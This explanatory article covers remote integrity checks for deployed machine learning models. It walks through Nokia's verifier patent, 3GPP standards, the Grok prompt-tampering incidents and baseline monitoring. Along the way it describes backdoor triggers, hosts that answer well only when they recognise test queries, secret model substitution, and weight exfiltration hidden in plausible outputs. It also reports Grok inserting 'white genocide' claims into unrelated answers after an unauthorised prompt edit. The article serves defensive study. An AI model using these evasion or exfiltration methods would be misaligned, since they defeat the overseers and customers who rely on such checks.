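# Remote integrity checks on deployed machine learning models

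## What is being checked, and who might be dishonest

A remote integrity check on a machine learning model is a way to find out from a distance whether a model in use still behaves like the model somebody approved. A party that suspects a problem sends records of the model's behaviour to a second party that it trusts. The second party compares those records with how the intact model should behave and reports whether it found an anomaly. It sometimes also recommends a next step, such as discarding the model. These checks are needed because one company often trains a model, another uses it, and a third owns the computers it runs on, and none of them can see everything the others do.

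The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to predict, classify or generate something. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the model's rules by repeatedly running it on examples and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network influences another. A small forecasting model may have a few thousand weights, while a large language model, which produces text, has billions. Deployment means installing the trained model where it does live work, and the weights usually stay fixed after that. In the simplest sense, then, a deployed model is intact if its weights exactly match those in the approved file.

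Users almost never interact with a model alone. They use what Bengio and colleagues call a system, which is one or more models plus the software around them, such as a chat window or a content filter. Changing any of these parts can change the output.

### A model that forecasts cell load

Suppose a mobile phone company buys a model that forecasts cell load, the amount of traffic that the antennas covering one small area will have to carry over the next hour. The supplier trained the model and ships it in a container, a sealed software package holding everything the model needs to run. The phone company can enter traffic counts and read the forecasts, but it cannot look inside the container because the supplier encrypts the contents to stop customers from copying them. At night, the network uses the forecasts to decide which radio equipment to switch off.

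One week, the forecasts for the districts around the airport are too low. An engineer also notices that the server was busy at three in the morning, when nobody had asked for a forecast. Both events are suspicious, but they could have ordinary explanations.

The supplier in this example is the producer, the party that trained the model or supplies it. The phone company is the operator, the party that uses the model in its own service and must decide whether to keep it. Here it also owns the servers. If another party, such as a cloud company, runs the model on its machines, that party is the host. The verifier is the trusted second party that examines the evidence.

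The evidence is monitoring data that the operator records while the model runs: processor and memory use, network connections, inputs, outputs, and explanations of which inputs drove a given output. The verifier compares this data with a baseline, a record of how the intact model is expected to behave. For the forecasting model, a baseline might specify that the container uses the processor only after a request, contacts one network address, and returns a number between 0 and 100.

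The verifier's answer is called the verdict. As in a medical test, a verdict is positive if the verifier found an anomaly and negative if it found none. Every check has a false positive rate, the share of intact models that it wrongly flags. An operator that runs a check with a false positive rate of 1 percent on 200 intact models should expect about two false alarms each time.

A party with black-box access to a model sees only its inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees the weights and internal computations. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the two terms by what an attacker knows, but they apply equally well to a defender. The phone company has black-box access to its container, and a verifier holding the decryption key would have white-box access.

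### How a deployed model comes to differ from the approved one

The most direct way to change a deployed model is to alter its weights. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) built 270 altered image classifiers to study how well outside checks detect such changes. They used six kinds of alteration: retraining the last layer, a targeted attack, planting a backdoor, flipping individual bits, quantization (storing each weight with fewer digits) and pruning (setting small weights to zero). Engineers routinely quantize and prune models to make them cheaper to run. A host that does this to a customer's model without asking may see it as saving money, but the customer is still not getting the model it approved.

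Tampering here means any unauthorised change to a model's weights, structure, instructions or surrounding software. Bengio and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for secret interference with a system's development.

A host can also leave the approved model unchanged but answer requests with a different one. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on auditing commercial language models, describes a provider that bills for the advertised model while sending a fraction ρ of requests to a cheaper substitute. No single response reveals this. If ρ is 10 percent and the provider picks requests at random, a customer who sends 20 test questions has a 12 percent chance (0.9 to the twentieth power) of never reaching the substitute, in which case even a test that recognised it perfectly would find nothing wrong.

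The dishonest party may also be a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found undisclosed model substitution, weaker capabilities and different safety behaviour. These resellers often switch suppliers without notice, so the result of a check may no longer hold a month later.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. NIST gives the example of an image classifier that assigns an attacker's chosen label to any picture containing a small white square. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would notice the behaviour. In the cell-load model, the trigger might be an odd sequence of traffic counts that makes the forecast drop to nearly zero.

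Somebody can add a backdoor after approval, which changes the weights. A dishonest producer can also train one in from the start, which is harder to detect because the model never changes after approval. Its weights file will match the original, and the model will match a baseline the producer recorded from it.

A supplier could also hide malicious code in the package around the model. NIST notes that suppliers of model technology may add such code to a model. The cell-load container could hold good weights alongside a small program that copies the phone company's traffic data to an outside address. The forecasts would stay accurate, and only the processor use and network connections would look wrong. The activity at three in the morning fits this explanation fairly well, but a badly run maintenance job could also account for it.

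Hardware faults can corrupt a model even when nobody is attacking it. In the common 32-bit format for storing numbers, flipping a single bit can change a weight from 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10^38. Attackers can also cause such errors. In a rowhammer attack, an ordinary program on the same machine as the model exploits electrical disturbance between neighbouring memory cells to flip bits.

A producer may also update its model to try to improve it, without telling anyone. *Real Money, Fake Models* acknowledges that even the official services it used for comparison may undergo unannounced fine-tuning (further training on new data). Whether an undisclosed update counts as tampering depends on what the parties agreed. Either way, the baseline is now out of date, and a verifier who relies on it will report an anomaly.

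Drift is a change in inputs or accuracy over time that nobody caused on purpose. If a new terminal opens at the airport, travellers produce traffic patterns that the training data never contained, and the forecasts come out too low even though the model's weights haven't changed. Installing a fresh copy would not help, because the model needs to be retrained.

*API-TAIL* points out that honest providers serve the same model in different ways because their software and settings vary. A verifier who treats every difference as tampering will therefore accuse many honest providers.

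### Changed instructions: Grok in 2025

Somebody can also change a language model's behaviour without changing its weights, by editing the system prompt, a block of text that the developer usually places ahead of whatever the user types. Such an edit takes minutes. Three public examples in one year involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who thought the change would help, and said the company reversed it once users pointed it out (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). He added that the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation (Newsday, 2025).

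The best-known case came on 14 May, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Late the next day, xAI explained that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In the statement, which the technology news site VentureBeat printed in full, xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not name the person responsible or describe exactly what had changed.

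On 8 July Grok praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which had been active for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces the company's apology, which called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* lists the instructions xAI blamed, including one to reply to posts "just like a human". The company did not describe this update as unauthorised, so by its own account July was a bad release, whereas February and May were cases of tampering from inside the company.

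These accounts all come from xAI, and no outsider examined the weights. If they are right, a check that compared the weights file with the approved copy would have passed Grok on all three occasions. The changes showed in Grok's behaviour instead. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tried the bot in May with a photograph from a dog show and got an answer about white farmers. She told Newsday that chatbot outputs normally vary, but these kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that somebody had hard-coded them. This crude black-box test worked because the change was so blatant.

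Publishing the prompts did not reliably show what Grok was running on either. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noticed that a line xAI blamed for the July posts was missing from the entire history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. A verifier using that copy as a baseline would have compared Grok with instructions it was not running on.

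### Two arrangements

Work on integrity checks often runs together two situations in which different people have reason to lie.

In one case, an honest operator, such as the phone company, suspects the model it was given. The phone company controls its own servers, so it can record whatever the container does and pass the records to a verifier. The possible culprits are the producer and anyone who could have altered the package in transit. However, the verifier has to trust the operator to be honest. A phone company that wanted to escape an expensive contract could falsify its logs to incriminate its supplier.

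In the other case, an owner or a customer suspects the host. The owner may pay a cloud company to run the model, or the customer may pay for a named language model and wonder which model is actually answering. Logs from the host are weak evidence here because the host is the suspect. The owner, the customer or an auditor must gather evidence independently, usually by sending questions to the service and studying the answers. Many of these questions are fingerprint queries, inputs chosen because the model's answer is likely to change if somebody alters the model.

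Hoque and colleagues point out that the host can read every incoming query, choose every response and keep a copy of the original model. A host that can tell test questions from ordinary ones can therefore choose to behave well only when it is being tested. Their results indicate that the features that make a question a sensitive test also tend to make it recognisable.

| | An operator suspects the model | An owner or customer suspects the host |
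|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence | The operator, from records on its own machines | The owner, customer or auditor, by querying the service |
| Who could falsify it | The operator, or malicious code in the package if it can reach the records | The host, which controls every response |
| Where the baseline comes from | Usually the producer, who may be a suspect | The owner's own copy; a customer has to find a trustworthy reference |
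| Who acts on the verdict | The operator, who keeps or discards the model | The owner, who withdraws the model, or the customer, who changes provider |

The two can overlap. If the phone company moved its container to a rented cloud server, it would have to worry about both the producer and the host, and it would no longer have sole control of its monitoring data.

### The roles in RFC 9334

Computer security already has a vocabulary for this kind of exchange. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets it out. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published the document for information only, though people sometimes call it a standard.

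Birkholz and colleagues describe three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence against a policy and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to let a device onto a network. Their reference values correspond to the baseline, and their reference value provider, typically a manufacturer, corresponds to the producer.

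In the cell-load example, the attester is the phone company's server. RFC 9334 divides an attester into a target environment and an attesting environment that measures it. Here the target environment is the container, and the attesting environment is the monitoring software outside it. The phone company is also the relying party, which RFC 9334 allows because one entity can hold several roles.

The data follow what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model in RFC 9334, after the way an employer checks a job applicant's claims with a former employer. The attester sends evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier, and the verifier returns the result to the relying party. Unlike the relying party in that model, which forwards the evidence without reading it, the phone company has read the evidence, which is how the company became suspicious.

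The attestation roles fit less well when the host is the suspect. The host becomes the attester and the owner or customer the relying party, but a host answering ordinary queries makes no claims about itself, so the verifier has to infer everything from the responses. The roles fit properly only with attestation in the strict sense, where hardware or software provides signed evidence of which code and model are loaded. Birkholz and colleagues require that the target be unable to give false information to the environment that measures it. An ordinary host controls both, which is why the measuring environment is put in special hardware.

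The word "positive" can also confuse anyone moving between the two vocabularies, because a positive result in RFC 9334 means that the evidence passed, while a positive verdict in an anomaly check means that the model failed.

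## How a request for a verdict works, step by step

The fullest published description of such a check is a patent application by the telecoms equipment maker Nokia. Nokia filed a provisional version in August 2022 and the full application a year later. Prosecution Insights' *Abnormal Model Behavior Detection* (2026) lists the full application as US application 18/364,864. The design suits models that one company trains and another runs inside a mobile network, such as the one that forecasts cell load. Nokia specifies in detail who sends what to whom, but not how the verifier would recognise a bad model.

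### Why Nokia added a third party

A modern mobile network is largely software, divided into separate programs called network functions. One of these, the network data analytics function, produces statistics and forecasts about the network, such as cell load. 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, splits this function into a training function, which trains and supplies models, and an inference function, which runs them and passes on the results. The two parts can come from different vendors, so a phone company may run one vendor's model inside a competitor's software.

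Vendors guard their models because a competitor that reverse-engineers one can learn the algorithm and something about the training data. Nokia therefore assumes that no vendor trusts any other. Shipping the model encrypted in a container gives some protection, although Nokia concedes that a recipient could still extract the model. But the container also stops the phone company from checking whether somebody has hidden malware in the package or whether the forecasts are genuine.

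Nokia's approach lets a verifier trusted by the model's owner or the network operator open the model when something looks wrong. The operator can then have a sealed model examined without seeing inside it.

### Storing the model and fetching it

The producer starts by placing the model, usually encrypted, and its baseline in the network's analytics data repository. It also registers the model's identity with the network repository function, which is the network's directory and also the authorisation server that controls who may use what. Despite its name, this function does not store models.

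To get the model, the phone company sends the authorisation server a request with the model's name. The server checks that the company is allowed to have the model and returns an access token, a kind of digital pass. The company presents the token to the repository, which checks it and sends back the encrypted model with the baseline.

The token shows that the phone company is entitled to the model, but not that the model is intact. An intruder who had broken into the repository could give an altered package to a customer with a valid token. Nokia relies on encryption here and describes no signature or checksum that would let the company confirm that the package and the baseline are the ones the producer stored. Some forms of encryption let an attacker change data without being able to read it. One proposal in 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) closes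 this gap by giving each model a second key that protects its integrity, so that the recipient can detect changes. Both keys expire when the storage period ends.

The baseline can be trusted only as much as whoever writes it. Nokia allows a network operator that the vendors trust to write it instead of the producer, but an operator that cannot open the model knows less than the producer about how the model should behave.

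The baseline can also go out of date before the model arrives. 3GPP's *Procedure for ML Model Provisioning* allows a training function to train a requested model further before providing it. Unless the producer updates the baseline at the same time, the phone company will compare the retrained model with a description of the earlier version.

### Running the container and noticing a mismatch

The phone company now runs the container as a black box. Ordinary processors cannot calculate with encrypted weights, so some software has to decrypt them on the company's server while the model runs. Nokia does not explain where that software gets the key or what stops the company from copying the weights out of memory.

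Meanwhile, the company's monitoring software compares the container's behaviour with the baseline. It can do this continuously, at regular intervals or at random moments. Occasional checks use fewer resources but could easily miss a program that runs for one minute each night.

The company can treat a single mismatch as abnormal, or it can avoid reacting to every brief disturbance by waiting until a mismatch has occurred a set number of times or lasted for a set period. Nokia doesn't suggest values for either setting. In the cell-load example, if the container copies traffic data to an outside address at three each morning and the company waits for five mismatches, five nights of data will have left the network before anybody requests a verdict.

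Before turning to the verifier, the company can also test the model on adversarial samples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err, and compare its answers with the correct ones. If the company trusts the producer, it can use samples that came with the model. Otherwise it prepares its own from past data. Nokia treats a wrong answer as a likely sign of an attack on the model. This is a weak inference, because adversarial samples are designed to fool models that nobody has tampered with. The company would learn more by comparing the answers with those the intact model gave to the same samples before deployment.

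### The request and the opened model

When the company finds a mismatch or suspects an attack, it sends the verifier a request for anomaly detection. Only the monitoring data are required. The company may add its own finding, the reasons for it, and an "abnormal trust score", Nokia's term for how confident the company is that the behaviour is abnormal. Nokia gives no scale for the score and no method of calculating it, so 0.8 from one vendor's software may mean something quite different from 0.8 from another's. A verifier that handled the highest scores first would therefore favour software that produces inflated scores. Nokia also does not require proof that the monitoring data are genuine.

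The verifier might be another analytics function that the company trusts, or the management data analytics service, which analyses data for the people who manage the network. The verifier needs a copy of the encrypted model and the key before it can start.

Nokia lets the verifier take the model from either the repository or the phone company, and the choice can decide the verdict. If an intruder altered the container on the phone company's server after delivery, the repository's copy would still be clean. A verifier that downloaded that copy would find nothing wrong and return a negative verdict, even though the phone company's copy had been altered. If the phone company sends its own copy, the verifier examines the suspect copy, but the company could have altered it to incriminate the supplier. If every customer receives the same encrypted package, the verifier could fetch both copies and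 compare them bit by bit. Nokia does not include this step, and the comparison would miss a change that existed only in the running model's memory, such as a flipped bit.

The verifier then asks the authorisation server for the key. In Nokia's design, the server checks the phone company's rights before issuing an access token, but Nokia describes no similar check before the server releases the key. The message carrying the key is the most valuable in the exchange because whoever receives it can read the producer's model. An outsider posing as the verifier could do so without attacking the container.

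The verifier uses the key to decrypt the model, which gives it white-box access. Nokia then has the verifier "apply probe to the model internals" and use the monitoring data to judge whether the model is malicious. The verifier may also consult the baseline. Nokia gives no further detail on this central step and names no specific tests.

A verifier that checked only the weights would also miss malware elsewhere in the container. Nokia cites such malware as one reason for its design, but describes examining the decrypted model.

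### The verdict and what comes with it

The verifier must report whether it found an anomaly. If it did, the verifier may recommend discarding the model, but the phone company decides what to do. The verifier may also notify the producer and blacklist the vendor.

A bare yes or no leaves out much of what the phone company would want to know. The low forecasts around the airport might come from drift, a backdoor or a bad update, each of which calls for a different response. 3GPP's study contains two proposals that return a fuller answer, though they detect misbehaving network functions rather than misbehaving models. One reports the severity of the problem, the functions that probably caused it, the functions it affected, and whether it looks like an attack or a genuine error. The other also names a cause, such as a configuration fault, an overload or a type of attack. Both attach a confidence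 level when they predict a problem. Nokia's format would allow a verifier to send such details but does not require them.

Nokia also sets no time limit for the verdict and does not specify whether the phone company should keep using the forecasts while it waits. A network that relies on them every night to switch off radio equipment needs a rule for that period. The company could leave all the equipment on, which uses more electricity, or return to an older forecasting method.

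More importantly, Nokia's patent application gives no detection algorithm for the verifier, no false positive rate, and no experiment testing whether the procedure catches a tampered model. A patent application does not need these, but without them an operator cannot estimate how many sound models it would discard or how many bad ones it would keep.

### What the mobile standards specify

3GPP began studying the subject in May 2022, three months before Nokia's provisional filing, and raised many of the same concerns. It noted that models usually belong to whoever designed them and that the repository is not fully trustworthy. The existing authorisation rules controlled access to a service, or to an operation within it, which was too coarse for deciding who may fetch a particular model.

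The study belongs to Release 18, one of the numbered packages in which 3GPP issues its standards. It is a technical report, so its recommendations are not binding until they enter a specification. For shared models, 3GPP concluded that the authorisation server should issue access tokens after checking information that both the producer and the consumer had registered, and that the repository should store models encrypted unless the training function and the repository are part of the same system and belong to the same vendor and security domain. The phone company and its suppliers have to agree among themselves on who trusts whom.

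3GPP's *Security aspects of enablers for Network Automation for 5G* (2023), a draft amendment to the main 5G security specification, turns these conclusions into a procedure. Its listed sources include Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei. The producer registers a list of vendors that may retrieve its models for a given kind of forecast. The authorisation server issues a token only if the requesting vendor is on the list. The training function then checks the token, chooses the model and records which network function may have it.

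The draft lets each vendor choose its encryption method and does not specify how keys reach those who need them. Nokia's design depends on key delivery, because its verifier cannot open anything until the authorisation server provides the key. Two vendors could both follow the draft and still have no common way of giving a verifier access.

One of the proposals in 3GPP's study follows nearly the same route as Nokia's, through the same repository and authorisation server, but gives the model's key to the consumer. The training function encrypts the key with the consumer's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the consumer can decrypt. The consumer then recovers the model's key and decrypts the model. The phone company could therefore inspect the forecasting model without a verifier's help, but the vendor would have to let its customer read the model. Nokia's verifier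 is useful only where the vendor refuses to allow this.

3GPP also considered whether the network should monitor for abnormal behaviour. Its study describes network functions that use unusual amounts of computing power or flood others with requests, possibly because of corrupted data, configuration errors or incompatible vendors. 3GPP objected that one proposed solution came with no evidence of precision, false positives or false negatives, and that an administrator "may take wrong action for the wrong detection". The same objection applies to Nokia's application. 3GPP decided not to write binding rules on abnormal network functions or on detecting cyber-attacks.

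3GPP's *Architecture enhancements for 5G System (5GS) to support network data analytics services* (2024), the Release 19 specification for the analytics function, contains procedures in which the training function monitors the accuracy of its models, sometimes with help from the inference function that runs them. It also includes a dedicated model-monitoring service. These procedures could reveal that the airport forecasts are too low, but not that a container is leaking data while forecasting well. They also put the training function, which may belong to the suspect, in charge of the monitoring. The specification lists no procedure in which a third party opens a model and returns a verdict.

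Later work still focuses on access. In a February 2026 draft of a newer security study, 3GPP (2026) lists two key issues, which are authorising the members of an AI service and secure access to models. Meanwhile, models are likely to be transferred more often. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025), a survey of Release 19 and the studies approved for Release 20, lists the exchange of data and models between user applications and the cloud among the requirements for future networks.

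The route a model takes also affects who could tamper with it on the way. *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector*, from the European telecoms standards institute ETSI, covers three routes: the control plane, which carries the network's own signalling; the user plane, which carries customers' data; or a combination of both.

The storage and token steps in Nokia's design have close counterparts in 3GPP's work. The study's conclusions do not include the baseline, the request for a verdict, the release of the key to a verifier or the verdict. A phone company that wanted these would have to write them into its contracts and get its vendors to build them.

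### The patent office's first answer

On 27 February 2026 a US patent examiner rejected claims 1 to 12 and claim 19 of Nokia's application. The broadest, claim 1, covers any apparatus that obtains a model and its expected behaviour, monitors the model as it runs, and compares the two. Claim 7 adds the request to a trusted second apparatus and that apparatus's positive or negative response. Claim 8 adds the recommendation to discard, and claim 9 adds the decision whether to follow it.

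According to Prosecution Insights, the examiner's first ground was that all the rejected claims describe an abstract idea, which US law does not allow anyone to patent on its own. The examiner reasoned that a person could watch a system, compare it with a known baseline and notice a difference, either mentally or with pen and paper, and that sending the request and receiving the verdict were routine uses of a network. This reading is harsh for a design meant for containers that run day and night, but it reflects how little method the claims contain, since claim 1 would cover almost any comparison between what a model does and what somebody expected of it.

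The second ground was that claims 1, 7, 8, 9 and 19 were not new. The examiner cited US application 2021/0224425 by Nasr-Azadani and others, which describes a system for protecting a working model against manipulated inputs. A detection engine inspects each piece of incoming data. If the data look safe, the system transforms them as needed and passes them to the model for a prediction. If they look adversarial, the engine raises an alert and calls a second set of programs to inspect them more closely.

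A component in that second set, the model evaluator, then tests whether the working model can withstand the attack the engine detected. If it can, the model stays in service, although the system preferably does not run it on the suspicious data. If it cannot, the evaluator triggers retraining. The retrained model replaces the old one, and the detection engine receives an update so it will recognise the attack next time.

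The examiner matched these parts to Nokia's claims, reading the second set of programs as the trusted second apparatus, a finding that the model was not robust as a positive verdict, and replacing the model as a recommendation to discard it. US examiners give claims their broadest reasonable interpretation, and Nokia's wording is loose enough to allow these readings.

As integrity checks, the two systems are much less alike. Nasr-Azadani's robustness test can fail a model whose weights are exactly those somebody approved, and it can pass a model with a backdoor if the detected attack is unrelated to the trigger. The passages the examiner cited also do not describe a sealed model or a key held by a third party. Nokia's claim 10, which covers retrieving an encrypted model and its expected behaviour from a repository, is not among the claims the examiner found in Nasr-Azadani's system. The examiner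 rejected it as part of the abstract idea, treating the retrieval as routine.

For claims 2 to 4, which specify what to monitor, the examiner combined Nasr-Azadani's system with a 2015 application by Chen and others. Chen's software runs on phones and similar devices. It records an application's connections, port numbers and use of system resources, and classifies the behaviour as benign or not. The examiner considered it obvious to add this kind of monitoring to a system that already compared a model's predictions with expected results. The examiner seems right on the technical point, since a check on processor use and network addresses works the same way whether the container holds a forecasting model or any other program. This also helps operators, who can use established security tools for this monitoring.

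The rejection was non-final, so Nokia could amend the claims or argue against it. On 19 April 2026, the case record showed no further action. US law allows an applicant at most six months to reply, so by the end of August Nokia had either replied or let the application lapse.

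## Baselines and the first alarm

In Nokia's design, the baseline comes with the model. It describes four things that the phone company can observe from outside the container: when the model uses the processor, which addresses it contacts, what its outputs look like, and what kind of explanation fits its answers. A mismatch in any of these can raise the first alarm, before a verifier has checked anything.

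The producer can declare what to expect, for instance that every forecast is a number between 0 and 100. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that declared rules can have version numbers. The phone company could use these numbers to check that its baseline belongs to the version of the model it is running.

The alternative is to watch intact models and record what they do. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) ran 600 harmless models of their own and about 1,000 more from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. They recorded how the models used files, network connections and other programs, and checked each new kind of action by hand before allowing it. They made a separate list of allowed actions for each framework (the software library that loads and runs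 a model) and each phase of use, such as loading. Each list had only 4 to 21 entries. They argue that such short lists are enough because models in the same framework do almost the same things to the machine, whereas ordinary programs vary much more, and even two text editors may have good reasons to open completely different files.

The baseline must come from the right kind of model. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested an earlier detector that had learned normal behaviour from text-generating models. It flagged all 336 test files, 252 of which were harmless.

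### Resource use

An intact forecasting model should sit idle until a request arrives. Nokia's baseline ties processor use to requests and otherwise allows only the small amount needed to keep a waiting process running. Any use above that level without a request is a mismatch. The container might be copying data, mining cryptocurrency or training another model on the phone company's hardware.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine counters that NVIDIA graphics processors already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Reading them once a second caused no measurable slowdown and required no access to weights or data.

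Combining several counters helps distinguish workloads. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compared six workloads on one graphics processor. A stand-in for a cryptocurrency miner drew 87 watts, twice the idle level, while the utilisation counter read 0 percent. A rowhammer attack showed 100 percent utilisation but drew only 237 watts, compared with 349 watts for ordinary training. No other program was using the processor during these tests, so readings from a shared server would be harder to interpret.

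Resource use reveals almost nothing about edited weights, because multiplying by 0.7 takes as long as multiplying by 0.5. But it can reveal a change in the model's structure. *ShadowScope* (2025), for example, used signals from a graphics processor's activity to detect an attack that made a neural network skip its second layer.

Some unexpected activity is harmless. Frameworks often load components only when a model first needs them, so the first request after a restart causes more activity than usual. Digregorio and colleagues avoid this by finishing this loading before they start recording. A scheduled health check inside the container would also use the processor when no one has requested a forecast.

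*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that whoever runs the machine also controls the software that reads the counters. That is acceptable when the phone company suspects its supplier. But a dishonest host could report false readings, so an auditor would need its own instrument, such as a current probe on the power supply.

### Network connections

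The baseline lists the addresses and ports (numbered channels on a machine) that the container may use. For a sealed forecasting model, the list might contain only the server it runs on. A connection to anywhere else could mean the container is sending out traffic data or letting an outsider control it.

Ali and Case built ModelShield, which runs a model and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or a connection. It then searches the record for 195 harmful patterns. To detect the theft of a login key, for example, it checks whether the model opened the key file, read it, connected to an outside address and sent data over that connection. The tool requires the whole sequence because harmless models also use the network, sometimes to download their own weights. An earlier system flagged individual suspicious calls, and 84 percent of the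 models it flagged were harmless.

ModelShield flagged none of 252 harmless files but missed 37 of 84 files labelled malicious. Of the files it missed, 23 ran without doing harm, often just printing a message, and most of the others failed to run properly on the test machine. In a larger scan of 145,000 public models, the tool found 41 malicious ones. One gave its author remote control of the user's computer and had been downloaded 108 times in three days. Digregorio and colleagues observed no false positives when they applied their short lists to 77,974 public models.

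Both teams ran the models in a test environment, where code triggered by a particular input would probably stay inactive. The phone company's monitoring has an advantage because it tracks the container's behavior on real traffic.

A thief can also avoid making a forbidden connection by hiding data in permitted answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, study a compromised server that leaks a language model's weights through its choice of words, each of which looks plausible. A forecasting container could similarly hide data in the last digits of its forecasts. But a supplier will set off a false alarm if it moves its licence server to a new address without updating the baseline.

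### Outputs

The output baseline specifies the output's type, such as number or text, and its range. It catches crude damage. For example, if a flipped bit makes a weight enormous, the forecast will probably fall far outside 0 to 100.

A range check misses wrong forecasts that fall within the allowed range. If the load around the airport will be 60 and an altered model forecasts 20, the forecast is wrong but passes. The phone company could set narrower ranges for each district and hour, which would catch more errors but also raise false alarms, for example on the evening of a large concert.

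Faults in the surrounding software can break the rule too. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of model monitoring, distinguishes natural drift, caused by influences such as changing user behaviour, from "unnatural" drift, caused by faults such as mismatched data formats. If an update makes the phone company's own software report traffic in megabytes instead of gigabytes, the forecasts may leave their range even though nobody has changed the model.

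### Explanations

Explanations can be local, covering one answer, or global, covering the model's general behaviour. Nokia's baseline records only the expected type of explanation, which is a weak test because an altered model can still produce explanations of the same type. Comparing the contributions in the explanations reveals more.

Suppose a model forecasts traffic by adding a constant, 0.6 times the traffic an hour ago, and 0.3 times the traffic at the same hour last week. If both inputs are 10 units above average, the first raises the forecast by 6 units and the second by 3. If a trigger made the model ignore recent traffic, the explanation would show the operator that the first input's contribution had fallen to zero, but only while the trigger was present.

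An attacker who halved both weights would reduce the contributions to 3 and 1.5. The forecasts would be too low, but the last hour would still account for two thirds of the total, so a check on relative importance would not detect the change.

Ordinary changes in traffic can cause false alarms. If the last hour is exactly average and the same hour last week was 20 units above average, their contributions are 0 and 6. The largest contribution now comes from a different input, although the weights have not changed. *FMMO* (2026) uses explanations to look for drift because a deployed model's logic is fixed, so a change in its explanations can point to a change in its inputs.

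The operator should also calculate the explanations itself, by changing one input at a time and seeing how the forecast changes, because a malicious container could return false ones.

### Stored adversarial inputs

Nokia's follow-up test with adversarial inputs works better if the company has stored the intact model's answers alongside the correct ones.

An intact model might get 62 of 100 such inputs right. If the model later gives the same 100 answers, including the 38 mistakes, the test has found no change. If 15 answers differ from the stored ones, something has changed, even if the score is still 62. The correct answers are still useful for judging how much harm the change has done. For a forecast, the company also has to decide how close the prediction must be to the measured traffic to count as correct. Owners can design fingerprint queries to be more sensitive than inputs made for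 an attack.

### Measuring drift

Monitoring tools usually look for three kinds of drift. Feature drift is a change in the inputs, prediction drift is a change in the outputs, and concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the correct answers. Operators test for feature drift by comparing old and new inputs. They test for concept drift by comparing old and new prediction errors, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, so they must wait until the correct answers arrive. The phone company waits only an hour to learn the true load.

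A standard test for feature or prediction drift is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check whether their applicants have changed. The analyst sorts old and new values into the same k groups and calculates

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j), summed over the groups j = 1 to k,

where q_j is the share of old values in group j and P_j is the share of new ones. Identical distributions give zero.

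Suppose 20 percent of last month's forecasts were low, 50 percent medium and 30 percent high. This month the shares are 40, 50 and 10 percent. The low group adds 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.14, the medium group adds nothing, and the high group adds −0.2 × ln(1/3), or 0.22. The PSI is therefore about 0.36. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial change.

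These limits are rough. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that the proper limit depends on the sample size and the number of groups. The PSI also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one of the samples. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), the average PSI for one simulated shift exceeded 0.25, but 27.5 percent of the samples fell below that limit. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the PSI, so an analyst can choose a false alarm rate instead of using a fixed limit.

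The phone company cannot tell from the PSI why its forecasts changed. Suppose the intact model forecasts 0.9 times the current traffic. If traffic falls by a fifth everywhere, every forecast becomes 0.72 times the old traffic (0.9 × 0.8). If traffic stays the same but somebody changes the model's weight from 0.9 to 0.72, the forecasts are the same as in the first case, and so are their average, spread and PSI.

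Checking the inputs distinguishes these two cases, because only the fall in traffic changes them. It helps less when both happen together. If somebody alters the model in the week a new airport terminal opens, input drift alone could explain the strange forecasts.

The cause also affects who should hear about the problem. The patent *Machine Learning (ML) Model Retraining in 5G Core Network* (Kessler, Garcia Martin and Monjas Llorente) describes a function that watches for drift and notifies the function that trains the model. This makes sense for drift because the model may need retraining. If the cause is tampering, the same message could warn a suspect, so the phone company should ask the verifier for a verdict instead.

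### Replaying fixed inputs

To distinguish drift from a changed model, the phone company can run the model on a few hundred past inputs when it first arrives and store the outputs. Later, the company can run the same inputs again and compare the results. In the example above, the intact model always outputs 45 for an input of 50, whatever is happening at the airport, while the altered model outputs 36.

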